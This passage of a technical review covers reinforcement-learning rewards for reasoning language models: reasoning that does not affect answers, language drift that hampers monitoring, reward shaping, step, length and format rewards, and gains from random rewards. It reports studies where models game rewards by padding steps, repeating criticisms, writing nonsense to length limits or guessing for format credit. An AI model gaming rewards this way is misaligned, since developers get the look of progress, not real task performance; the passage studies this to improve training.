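### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

A model might also write reasoning that has no effect on its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, developed two measures to detect this. For the first, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), they cut the reasoning off after token k and make the model answer at once. They record p_k, the probability of the answer that the model gave after its full reasoning of T tokens. Then

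CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

where the sum runs over every cut-off point and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the probability is 0.1 throughout the first half of the reasoning and 0.9 throughout the second, CIR is about 0.18, using natural logarithms. If it is 0.9 from the first token, CIR is zero, and the reasoning did not affect the answer.

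The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether the reasoning supports the answer. The researchers delete the answer from the reasoning and ask another model, GPT-4o-mini, to work out the answer, once with the original question and once without it. SR is the share of cases in which the two results agree.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, an instruction-tuned model, with outcome rewards on 40 logic, algorithm and mathematics tasks. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17, and CIR ended below 0.1 on 18. They then repeated the training with a prompt that told the model to answer directly. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, accuracy was about the same without reasoning. On the others, accuracy was 18 percentage points higher with reasoning. In an extreme case, after training on a number puzzle called futoshiki, Llama 3.2-3B wrote "reasoning process here", the placeholder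 text from its prompt, and then its answer.

Both measures, CIR and SR, rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. They also rose on the hardest problems in MATH, where accuracy went from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. This is probably because outcome rewards strengthen the link between reasoning and answer when the model cannot do the task without writing out the steps. The result is therefore less worrying for competition mathematics than for simple tasks. The models were small and had at most 1,024 tokens for reasoning, so the proportions may not carry over to a system like R1-Zero. Fine-tuning on 64 worked examples before RL raised both measures, as did extra rewards for the reasoning.

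### Language drift

An outcome reward does not require readable language either. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) study language drift, in which a model's text becomes ungrammatical or its words take on new meanings. They suspected that drift occurs when a model has to find a new way to solve a task, but not when training only brings out an ability it already has.

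Researchers trained three base models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, on the grade-school word problems of GSM8K. They did five runs of RL and five of SFT on written solutions for each model. Before this training, the models kept generating further questions after answering, so the researchers checked both the first and the last answer in each output. By this count, Qwen already solved about 61% of the problems. RL raised its accuracy to 79%, and much of the training went into learning to stop after answering. Llama's accuracy rose from 8% to 23% and Gemma's from 3% to 12%.

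To estimate drift, Sullivan and Koller showed three other models part of each chain of thought, without the question, and had them guess the answer. For Llama and Gemma, the guesses were worse when the reasoning came from RL-trained models than from SFT-trained ones, even when the two had similar accuracy. One Llama model, for instance, confused the price of grooming a dog with the price of the dog. For Qwen there was almost no difference. Within both the Llama and Gemma families, models trained with RL from different random seeds also had more trouble following each other's reasoning than their SFT counterparts did, which suggests that each run drifted in its own direction.

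The pattern fits the hypothesis, but Qwen was the only model that could already do the task, so some other difference between the model families might explain the pattern. SFT on human solutions is also a demanding comparison because it teaches readable reasoning directly.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift limits the reward a model can earn. If this held in practice, developers would have to choose between the best performance and reasoning they can read to monitor the model. The theorem depends on how they define drift, which is the average over prompts of

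D_KL(P ‖ π)

where P is the distribution of human reasoning and answers, π is the model, and D_KL measures how badly π predicts text drawn from P. Suppose people give a particular wrong answer 10% of the time and the model gives it with probability ε. That answer adds a term of 0.1 × log(0.1/ε), which grows without limit as ε approaches zero. A model could therefore write plain English throughout and still have unlimited drift, simply by becoming certain of the right answer.

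Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in the theorem can come entirely from the answers. They reply that if people usually get a problem wrong, a model that writes human-like reasoning and then the right answer must be using the words differently from people. They have not yet tested the theorem in experiments. They cite DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language as evidence of the trade-off. However, they doubt that mixing languages counts as drift, since bilingual people do it too. When DeepSeek tested that reward on a 7-billion-parameter model, the model kept to one language, scored about the same in mathematics and did slightly worse at coding.

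## Reward shaping: extra rewards for steps, length and format

Developers often add rewards for approved steps, suitable length or correct format to make up for what an outcome reward ignores. The model may then learn to collect the extra reward instead of solving the problem. In a 1998 experiment, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle got extra reward for moving towards a goal. It learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward again on every lap.

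### A bonus that leaves the best answer unchanged

Suppose a developer gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and adds 0.1 for each step that a scorer approves. A correct solution with 5 approved steps receives 1.5. A wrong solution with 20 approved steps receives 2.0, so training favours adding unnecessary steps.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards avoid this problem. Take any function Φ, the potential, that gives a number to each state. For a move from state s to state s′, the extra reward is

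F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. In language-model training it is usually 1. Over an answer with T moves, the extra rewards add up to

Σ γ^t [γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If every finished answer has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s_0) remains. This depends on the prompt alone, so every answer to the prompt gets the same total bonus and the best answer stays the best.

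The bonus for approved steps is easy to repair this way. Let Φ be 0.1 times the number of approved steps so far. The model still earns 0.1 at each approved step, but it loses the accumulated bonus when it finishes the answer, because the potential returns to zero. The correct solution then ends with a total reward of 1.0 and the wrong one with 0. The bicycle would also gain nothing by riding in circles, since each lap returns it to the same potential.

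Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any extra reward of a different form can change the best policy in some task, so only potential-based shaping is safe without further knowledge of the task. Wiewiora (2011) showed that, for several algorithms that learn estimates of how good each state is, a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as a learner without it whose initial estimates come from Φ. A good potential therefore has the same effect as better initial estimates and doesn't change the learner's goal.

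### Why the safe bonus disappears in GRPO

If every rollout for a prompt gets the same bonus, the group average that GRPO subtracts rises by the same amount and the standard deviation does not change, so the update is the same as it would be without the bonus. Potential-based shaping can therefore help only if the algorithm assigns credit step by step.

Suppose the potential is the estimated chance of success given the text so far, and each step's reward is the change in potential. The potential is 0.25 at the prompt, rises to 0.75 after a good setup and falls to 0.05 after an arithmetic slip, and the final answer is wrong. The setup gets +0.50, the slip −0.70 and the final answer −0.05. These add up to −0.25, the outcome reward of 0 minus the starting potential. With the outcome reward alone, GRPO would make the good setup less likely along with the slip. If the estimates are accurate, step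 rewards give updates with the same average direction as the outcome reward but less noise. The model can also learn from a group in which every rollout failed, as long as some of the partial solutions had a chance of success.

Shaping can change which answer is best if the potential differs between finished answers. In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026), the potential is a learned score for the quality of the thinking, and under GRPO the shaping terms reduce to the score of the finished response. Because that score differs between answers, it does not cancel and works as an ordinary quality bonus, which may still be useful.

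GRPO assigns some credit to individual steps even with an outcome reward. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) proves that this happens whenever rollouts share the same opening text, even though the algorithm gives every token in an answer the same advantage, which *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) criticises. Suppose four of eight rollouts begin with step X and three of them succeed, while the other four begin with step Y and one succeeds. Each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1, so the net push is +2 on X and −2 on Y. The continuations in effect test the opening step, but this stops working once the rollouts' texts diverge.

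### How developers train a step scorer

A process reward model estimates whether each step of a solution is correct or useful. Early ones were trained on labels written by people. Lightman and colleagues released the best-known dataset of these labels, PRM800K, in 2023. It has 800,000 labels for steps in solutions to 12,000 problems, according to *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025). Researchers first used process reward models mainly to pick the best of several finished answers, and only later to train the model that writes the answers.

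A cheaper method needs only the final answers. A program cuts a solution off after a step, samples several continuations and records how many reach the right answer. If three of four do, the partial solution scores 0.75. Another method, PRIME, needs no cuts at all. As *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, it trains a second language model on whether whole answers were right and gives each token the reward

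β log(π_φ / π_ref)

where π_φ is the token's probability under the second model, π_ref is its probability under a fixed reference model and β sets the scale. A token that the second model finds twice as likely as the reference model does gets about 0.69β.

Rahman and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model to score solution steps without using answer keys. To label the training data, they had a 32-billion-parameter model check each solution 16 times and took a majority vote on every step. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step, the scorer reached 67.5 on the F1 measure, which balances accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions. A scorer trained on labels from a checker with access to the right answers reached 66.4. Access to the right answer can mislead a checker, because the checker tends to approve flawed steps when the solution's final answer is right and reject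 sound steps when the final answer is wrong.

A model rewarded for each correct step can collect rewards without making progress, for example by repeatedly restating the question. In 2024, Setlur and colleagues proposed rewarding progress instead, measured as the change a step makes in the chance that another model, the prover, will reach the right answer. Restating the question leaves that chance unchanged and earns no reward. The prover must be able to solve the problem some of the time but not always, because if it always succeeds or always fails, every step scores zero.

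The way a developer combines step scores also affects whether a model earns more reward for longer or shorter solutions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the reward for each step as log q, where q is the scorer's probability that the step is correct. If q is 0.9 for every step, twenty steps total −2.1 and five total −0.5, so this reward favours fewer steps, whereas a positive bonus per step favours more.

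### Failures with step rewards

DeepSeek listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts when it released R1. The team found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was right. Retraining the reward model whenever the language model found a way to exploit it would also have taken more compute and complicated training.

Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, had no more success. They trained three Qwen models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters on price puzzles and logic puzzles, about half of which had no solution. They split the reasoning by sentence, line and explicit step markers. They scored the steps with a language-model judge, a program that compared intermediate values with the true ones, and heuristics based on the model's uncertainty. Some versions rewarded the reasoning and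 the answer separately, and others blended the two. None produced a useful learning signal for any model on either kind of puzzle. The paper gives no scores for these trials, so readers can't tell how close any of them came.

An unreliable judge can't be the whole explanation, because comparing intermediate values requires little judgement. A lack of successful attempts better explains the price puzzle results. Before training, the models solved less than 1% of the solvable puzzles, and GRPO alone taught all three to answer "Unknown" every time, which is right half the time. Starting with easier puzzles raised the 3-billion-parameter model to 94%. Adding a correct solution to each group of rollouts raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model to 99%. But on the logic puzzles, step rewards did not help the smaller model even though it had successes to learn from, since ordinary GRPO raised it to 78%.

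In other experiments the model learned to exploit the step reward:

- *Stop Summation* (2025) traces one failure to adding up step scores. The scorer preferred steps that sounded like thinking, so the model wrote more of them and fewer steps that worked towards a solution. The proposed remedy is to score a solution by its worst step, which makes padding worthless. With an unsuitable baseline, another model learned to put its whole solution into one enormous step.
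- A critic model in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) got a process reward for matching human criticisms. Late in training it repeated identical criticisms, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell.
- *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained agents to edit video. With a fixed weight on the process reward, they scored below outcome-only GRPO on every type of task but one. Late in training, the model kept calling tools to gather evidence but often stopped before committing to a result. The researchers reduced the problem by lowering the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30, which kept the guidance early in training and left the outcome reward to decide the rest.

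### A success, and what it costs

Rahman and colleagues used their scorers to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model first learned from demonstrations to mark its steps, which brought it to an average of 34.5% on six mathematics tests. From there, RL with an answer key raised the average to 43.9%, while RL with a scorer that writes out its reasons before judging each step raised it to 47.4%. The model trained with that scorer led on all six tests, though by only one problem on each of the two AIME tests. RL with a scorer that gave no reasons reached 44.1%, about the same as with the answer key.

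The best-performing reward was not a reward for steps, however. The scorer judges every step and then gives a verdict on the whole solution, and only that verdict enters the reward. Checking the steps makes the verdict better informed, but the model gains nothing by adding more of them. The team also tried rewarding steps directly, with

0.4 × (share of steps approved) + 0.6 × (verdict)

where the verdict is 1 or 0. Even then, a rejected solution earns at most 0.4 and an accepted one at least 0.6, so padding can't make the first beat the second. The scorer had also learned from a model more than four times the size of the one in training, which may account for part of the gain.

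Another obstacle to step-by-step credit is the number of tokens it requires. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a reward based on continuations. They cut each solution at five points and sampled four continuations from each point. If a continuation is on average half as long as a full solution, the 20 continuations take ten times as many tokens as the solution itself, or 91% of the total, which matches the share the team measured.

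After the same number of updates, Qwen2.5-1.5B trained with this reward scored 1.5 percentage points higher on MATH problems than with outcome-only GRPO. But 50 of these updates used as many tokens as 584 ordinary ones. The step reward scored 14.3 points lower with equal tokens and 7.8 points lower with equal training time. Using one continuation per cut reduced these gaps to 6.8 and 2.2 points. Choosing problems that the model was likely to solve about half the time was a better use of compute, raising accuracy by 0.8 points at equal tokens. All the models in these comparisons had 4 billion parameters or fewer and wrote answers of at most 768 tokens. Step credit might help more in longer solutions, although continuations would also take more compute there.

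In a separate experiment, Singh and colleagues found that even an accurate step reward can hurt performance. When they gave the continuation-based reward a large weight, accuracy fell from 25% to 12%, although the updates still pointed in nearly the same direction as an independent estimate of the best update. The model moved about 30 times as far from its starting point as it did with a small weight, which suggests that training optimized an accurate reward too strongly.

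Scorer quality therefore only partly explains why step judgements succeeded or failed. They helped when they contributed to a single verdict on the whole solution, or when they influenced only the early part of training. They failed when the model could get more reward by producing more steps, and when it had too few successes to learn from.

### Rewards for length

Developers may want shorter answers to save computing time, or longer ones if a model has stopped reasoning. Let r be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, L the length in tokens, L* a target length and λ a small constant. Four simple options are:

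- a penalty, r − λL
- a plain bonus, r + λL
- a target, r + λ min(0, L − L*), which penalises only answers shorter than L*
- a bonus for correct answers only, r + λL if the answer is correct and L is below L*, and r otherwise

With λ at 0.0005 and a target of 1,000 tokens, they give these scores.

| Answer | Penalty | Plain bonus | Target | Bonus if correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 300 tokens | 0.85 | 1.15 | 0.65 | 1.15 |
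| Correct, 3,000 tokens | −0.50 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wrong, 300 tokens | −0.15 | 0.15 | −0.35 | 0 |
| Wrong, 8,192 tokens | −4.10 | 4.10 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty ranks a short wrong answer above a long correct one, and the plain bonus ranks the longest answer first even though it is wrong.

Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, tried all of these except the penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to make yes-or-no judgements about content at Netflix, using human judgements as the correct answers. On one task, ordinary GRPO cut the average response from about 300 tokens to 170 and lowered the score from 0.805 to 0.749, where 1 is perfect. The plain bonus made the model write repetitive nonsense up to the 8,192-token limit, and the score fell to 0.210. With the target, responses reached about 990 tokens, but the model padded them with coherent, useless text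 before guessing, and it scored 0.760. With the bonus for correct answers, responses averaged 980 tokens and the score was 0.851. The formula would lead us to expect that length, because the bonus is largest just below the target and vanishes at it.

Length alone can't explain the difference between 0.760 and 0.851. Once every response is close to the target, both formulas rank answers only by correctness, and GRPO's normalisation makes the updates nearly identical. The difference probably arose earlier in training, when the model trained with the target reward could avoid the penalty by padding a wrong answer.

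GRPO can also amplify a small length penalty. Suppose all four rollouts for an easy prompt are correct, three with 1,000 tokens and one with 1,400. A penalty of 0.0001 per token gives scores of 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.86. After division by the standard deviation, the advantages are +0.58 for each short answer and −1.73 for the long one. A penalty a tenth as large would produce the same advantages. When every answer is correct, length alone therefore determines the update, however small the penalty per token is. When every answer is wrong, an ordinary penalty rewards giving up quickly, but a penalty that applies only to correct answers has no effect.

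In early trials for *Think Right*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that simply favouring short rollouts sharply reduced accuracy along with length. Their method, TRAAC, gives a length reward only to correct answers and compares each answer's length with those of answers to similarly difficult problems. It also trains on copies of the reasoning with less important steps removed. On four tests, it raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B from 39.8% to 48.2% and cut the average length from 7,600 tokens to 4,800. Some of the accuracy gain probably comes from finishing within the tests' 10,000-token limit, since the original model's answers to AIME problems averaged 9,200 tokens.

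Restricting the reward to correct answers doesn't make brevity free. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *InftyThink+*, trained models that reason in up to five rounds and summarise their work between rounds. They multiplied the outcome reward by

1 − ((n − 1)/5)²

where n is the number of rounds. A correct answer in one round earns 1, in three rounds 0.84 and in five 0.36, and a wrong answer always earns 0. The average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model was 44.1% before RL, 54.0% after RL with the outcome reward alone and 50.6% with the efficiency factor. The factor cut the average length from 20,000 tokens to 10,700, so the price of halving the length was 3.4 percentage points of accuracy.

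### Penalising the steps that contribute least

A length penalty on the whole answer penalizes a decisive calculation as much as a fourth recheck. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) penalize particular steps instead, using a method called SWAP. They divide the reasoning into chunks of about 350 tokens and measure how much each chunk raises the log-probability the model gives the right answer. A chunk that raises it above its previous highest value receives a reward equal to the rise.

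The target length is the median length of the correct answers to the same prompt. A longer answer has a total penalty of

P = λ(L − L*)/L*

and the share that falls on step k is proportional to exp(−g_k/τ), where g_k is the step's gain in log-probability and τ controls how uneven the shares are. With λ and τ at 1, an answer of 6,000 tokens with a target of 4,000 has a penalty of 0.5. If it had two steps with gains of 0 and 2, the useless step would bear 0.44 of that penalty and the useful one 0.06. The step rewards and penalties count only when the final answer is correct.

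The accuracy and length figures below are averages over mathematics, science and coding tests, except for the 14-billion-parameter model, whose averages exclude coding. L1 is an earlier method that trains a model to keep to a length stated in the prompt.

| Model and training | Accuracy (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, original | 42.3 | 9,988 |
| 1.5B, outcome reward and whole-answer penalty | 42.6 | 5,146 |
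| 1.5B, outcome and step rewards, no penalty | 45.7 | 6,613 |
| 1.5B, same rewards, fixed penalty per step | 42.7 | 2,930 |
| 1.5B, same rewards, penalty spread evenly | 46.3 | 5,499 |
| 1.5B, SWAP | 46.5 | 4,367 |
| 7B, original | 57.8 | 11,733 |
| 7B, L1 with an exact length | 53.7 | 4,855 |
| 7B, L1 with a maximum length | 54.3 | 4,897 |
| 7B, SWAP | 59.5 | 5,872 |
| 14B, original | 75.9 | 8,325 |
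| 14B, GRPO with no length term | 77.4 | 6,975 |
| 14B, SWAP | 77.6 | 4,324 |

Directing the penalty at unhelpful steps mainly reduces token use. The smallest model used 21% fewer tokens than with an evenly spread penalty, and its accuracy was almost the same. For the 14-billion-parameter model, ordinary GRPO accounts for 1.5 of the 1.7 points of accuracy gained over the original model. The comparison for the smallest model has no run with the outcome reward alone, so how much the step rewards contributed to its gain is uncertain.

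Li and colleagues also checked whether their measure identifies important steps. When they deleted a high-scoring step from a correct solution and let the model continue from there, accuracy fell by 11.6 percentage points, compared with 1.3 points for a low-scoring step. This is a good reason to trust the measure for steps in correct solutions, and the method uses it only on those.

Chen, Zhou and Hu (2026), in *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning*, adjusted an existing length penalty more gently, reducing it by up to 10% on passages that set up the reasoning and raising it by 10% on passages with repeated sentences. Responses were 3% shorter and pass@1 stayed at 62.1%, while pass@16 rose from 86.1% to 87.7%. The effect is small, but it suggests that a uniform penalty can suppress some less common ways of reaching an answer, which pass@1 would not show.

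### Rewards for format

A format reward can help a model that doesn't yet follow the required layout. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) found that this reward made training converge faster and helped base models that were poor at issuing search queries. *SSRL* (2025), which trains models to search their own knowledge in a set format, reports that models did better on every test with a format reward and that their responses grew drastically longer without one.

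The argument against a separate format reward is that the task already enforces the format, since a rollout scores zero if the grading program can't find its answer. Yan and colleagues relied on this and left a format term out of their reward. They ended a rollout as soon as it broke the format. In *STVG-R1* (2026), removing the format reward left the training curves almost unchanged because the model already used the format markers.

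A separate reward can also compete with the task. In *FrameThinker* (2025), a model could request more frames of a video before answering, but each request risked a formatting error. With a large format reward, the model learned to guess without requesting frames, since a well-formatted guess safely earned that reward. *MEM1* (2025) found that penalising malformed turns made an agent learn faster at first but finish with a score of 0.466, compared with 0.709 using the outcome reward alone.

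The argument that format rewards are redundant holds only if the answer checker is strict. Vikash Singh and colleagues used a checker that accepted the last number in a solution when the model had not put its answer in the required box, and models gradually stopped using the box. Accepting only boxed answers prevented this without lowering accuracy. A loose format rule is no better. Tang and colleagues found that their model could satisfy one while adding endless garbled text. A strict checker is probably enough if the model can already produce the layout. Otherwise, a small format reward early in training makes sense, because every rollout may score zero without it.

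### Faster learning, different habits and general skill

Accurate step scores and early format rewards can speed up learning, though step scores may use more compute than they save. A reward that grows with the number of approved steps, or with length regardless of correctness, changes what the model learns and usually makes it worse at the task. Length rewards for correct answers also change the model's habits, but in a way developers want, and the loss of accuracy can be small.

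The evidence on general skill is less consistent. Joykirat Singh et al. and Li et al. both tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, after several kinds of training for shorter reasoning. These included LC-R1, which rewards compression, and AdaptThink, which trains the model to choose between thinking first and answering immediately.

| Training method | Accuracy in *Think Right* (%) | Accuracy in the SWAP paper (%) |
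|---|---|---|
| None | 43.6 | 48.0 |
| L1 with a maximum length | 23.5 | 48.3 |
| LC-R1 | 28.8 | 48.1 |
| AdaptThink | 19.3 | 49.3 |

One set of results shows severe damage outside mathematics, and the other shows none. The first group capped answers at 10,000 tokens and the second at 32,768, but the caps can't easily explain such large gaps, because answers in the first test averaged fewer than 5,000 tokens. Differences in how the groups trained or prompted the models may matter more. Until someone resolves the conflict, neither set of results is a safe basis for a general claim about compression.

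The newer methods did little harm on the same questions. With training on mathematics alone, SWAP raised the 7-billion-parameter model's GPQA score from 48.0% to 49.8% but lowered its coding score from 31.5% to 30.9%. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, the efficiency factor left the GPQA score two percentage points lower than the outcome reward alone did, but still above the model's score before RL.

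## What happens when the reward is wrong or missing

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models with wrong and even random rewards. Some of the models improved almost as much as they did with correct rewards, so researchers may be wrong to credit an outcome reward when a model's scores rise.

The team mainly studied Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model specialised for mathematics. They trained it with GRPO for 300 steps and tested it on MATH-500, 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. The model scored 49.4% before training.

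| Which answers earn a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Those that match the answer key | 29.1 |
| Those that match the most common of 64 answers from the starting model | 27.1 |
| Those that match a label known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Each answer with probability 0.5, whatever it says | 21.4 |
| Any answer with something in the required box | 13.8 |

The wrong labels were the starting model's own most common answers to problems it usually got wrong. Many were close to correct, so the reasoning behind them may have been mostly sound. The random reward did not depend on the answers.

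Other models responded differently. OLMo 2 7B made large gains only with rewards based on the answer key. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct improved with informative rewards. Wrong and random rewards mostly left the performance of the Llama and OLMo models unchanged or made it worse.

### Why a random reward should average to nothing

Under GRPO, rewarding answers by coin toss does not favour correct answers on average, even when the model is usually right. Most of the rewarded answers are correct, but GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so it also penalises answers, and most of those are correct too. If six of eight rollouts are correct and the coin rewards four, then on average three of the rewarded rollouts and three of the penalised ones are correct. Each rollout is equally likely to get a positive advantage or a negative one of the same size, so the average push on every token is zero, although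 any single update still moves the model in some random direction.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, which in GRPO limits how much one batch can raise or lower a token's probability, typically to 20%. Once a token's probability has passed either limit, random rewards can therefore only push it back toward its value before the batch.

For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.6 and 0.4, and the two effects roughly balance. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, give the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit ever takes effect and the token's probability is pushed up on average. Training on noise should therefore make a model's most likely behaviour even more likely.

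### Reasoning in code

One such behaviour in Qwen2.5-Math-7B was writing Python. The model could not run code, but 65% of its answers contained a program, often followed by its predicted output. It got 60.9% of these answers right and 28.0% of the others. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%.

If both kinds of answer had kept their accuracy, that shift would have raised the overall score to about 59.5%, accounting for roughly half of the gain. Other habits must have changed as well, and the team noticed that the model repeated itself less.

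Experiments that directly changed the amount of code partly support this account. Rewarding any answer that contained the word "python" raised the score, and so did forcing the model to open with a sentence about using Python. The format reward stopped helping when the team withheld it from answers with code, but the wrong-label reward still produced its full gain on MATH-500 under the same restriction.

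The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B also wrote a lot of code, but its answers were right 39.9% of the time when it used code and 61.5% of the time when it didn't. Almost all of its gain came from problems where it switched from code to ordinary language.

When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, though some runs improved by chance. They left the exact mechanism open in 2025, but in a February 2026 revision they named clipping as the explanation and concluded that gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

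Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment and reached the opposite conclusion about clipping. Their runs without it often improved, and some of their runs with it got worse. Clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the rest of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This comparison of sizes is weaker evidence than it looks, because a small bias in one direction accumulates over many steps while random changes largely cancel. The training runs are better evidence against clipping, but both teams found that unclipped runs were unstable.

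Chen and colleagues propose that strong models benefit because they produce fewer wrong answers for the coin to reward. If n of G rollouts are correct, the correct ones lose an average of

n(G − n)/G

of the push they should have received. With 16 rollouts, the loss is 4 when eight are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But it is also 1.75 when only two are correct, and it always equals the entire push that a true reward would have given. The formula may explain why training is steadier for a model that is nearly always right, but not why its accuracy rises.

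### Leaked test problems

Wu and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that Qwen's pretraining data contained the test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and gave the right answer for 53.6%. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a version of LiveMathBench published after Qwen2.5, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

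This is strong evidence of contamination, the presence of test material in training data. To test whether contamination caused the gains, the researchers wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on expressions with five or ten steps. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and surpassed the starting model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains at best, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance.

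The comparison has two weaknesses. The correct reward was a score between 0 and 1 that rose as the answer got closer, so it carried more information than a right-or-wrong check. Long decimal arithmetic is also a different task from MATH-500, and a habit that helps with one may not help with the other. Shao and colleagues had some evidence against pure recall, since Qwen stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems. But wrong and random rewards each raised its AIME 2024 score by 10.2 points, while on AIME 2025, which is newer than the model's training data, rewards other than the answer key changed its score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

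Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked inside the network for signs that the model was recalling answers. As training with wrong rewards continued, Qwen2.5-Math-7B assigned higher probability to the MATH-500 answers but lower probability to the text as a whole. In Llama and OLMo, both probabilities fell. The researchers traced the effect to a few middle layers and could strengthen or weaken it by scaling particular neurons there. But they counted a problem as leaked if the model's answer was wrong before training and correct after it, which partly assumes what they wanted to show.

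### Gains on fresh problems

Leakage can't be the whole explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained saved versions of OLMo 2 7B from different points in its training with either true or random rewards, then tested them on newly generated word problems. Early in pretraining, neither kind of reward helped. By the end of pretraining, accuracy started at 2.5%, and true rewards raised it by an average of 79.5 points and random rewards by 4.3. Shortly after mid-training began, accuracy started at 13.5%, and random rewards raised it by an average of 26.8 points.

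Results varied widely around that average. Four of the eight runs reached 59% or more and produced most of the gain. Across twelve versions from mid-training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points in only three. Random rewards are therefore a poor training method, but they sometimes produce a large gain on problems whose answers the model can't have memorised.

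Mao and colleagues also trained two versions, one from just before mid-training and one from just after it began, on the same rollouts with the same random rewards. The later version gained 13.7 points with one set of rollouts and 4.5 with the other, while the earlier version gained 2.9 and 0.6. This counts against Chen and colleagues' explanation, since the number of wrong answers rewarded by accident was the same for both versions.

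In another experiment, the team replaced every question with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning, one version's score rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it never passed 23%. A model can't learn mathematics from meaningless questions, so the training must have changed how it used what it already knew. Mao and colleagues concede that the change may be superficial, such as a more reliable way of producing answers.

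The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) regards the cause of gains from random rewards as an open question because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Leaked problems probably account for much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, but random rewards can produce gains without them. Whatever the mechanism, the improvement draws on something from earlier training, because random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct.

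Accurate rewards still matter, although some researchers have concluded from experiments with randomly flipped rewards that RLVR tolerates errors well. If 40% of rewards flip at random, a correct answer earns 1 with probability 0.6 and a wrong one with probability 0.4, so the average update still favours correct answers. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that real checkers instead follow fixed rules. A mistake in an answer key penalises the right answer every time, and more sampling does not average out the error.

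### Training on a single problem

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) introduced RL on a single repeated problem. In Shao and colleagues' comparison, training on one correctly labeled problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 26.0 points, close to the 29.1-point gain from the full dataset. The method usually failed on models from other families. Random rewards raised the Qwen model's score by 21.4 points, so most of the gain from one problem may have little to do with the problem's content.

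*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that RL on a single well-chosen mathematics problem also improved reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a problem written to combine several subjects worked better. One problem can't contain much physics or biology, so these results fit the view that RL brings out knowledge the model already has. A run with random rewards on the same problem would show how much rewarding the correct answer contributes.

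### Rewards from the model's own answers

Some methods need no answer key because they reward a model for agreeing with itself. In *TTRL* (2025), the model answers each question several times, and every answer that matches the most common one earns a reward. This lets developers train on the test questions themselves without knowing the answers. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) uses confidence instead. Its reward, self-certainty, is

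(1/T) Σ D_KL(U ‖ π_t)

where T is the number of tokens, π_t is the model's distribution over the next token and U gives every token the same probability. With a vocabulary of only two tokens, a 50–50 prediction scores 0, a 90–10 prediction about 0.5 and a 99–1 prediction about 1.6.

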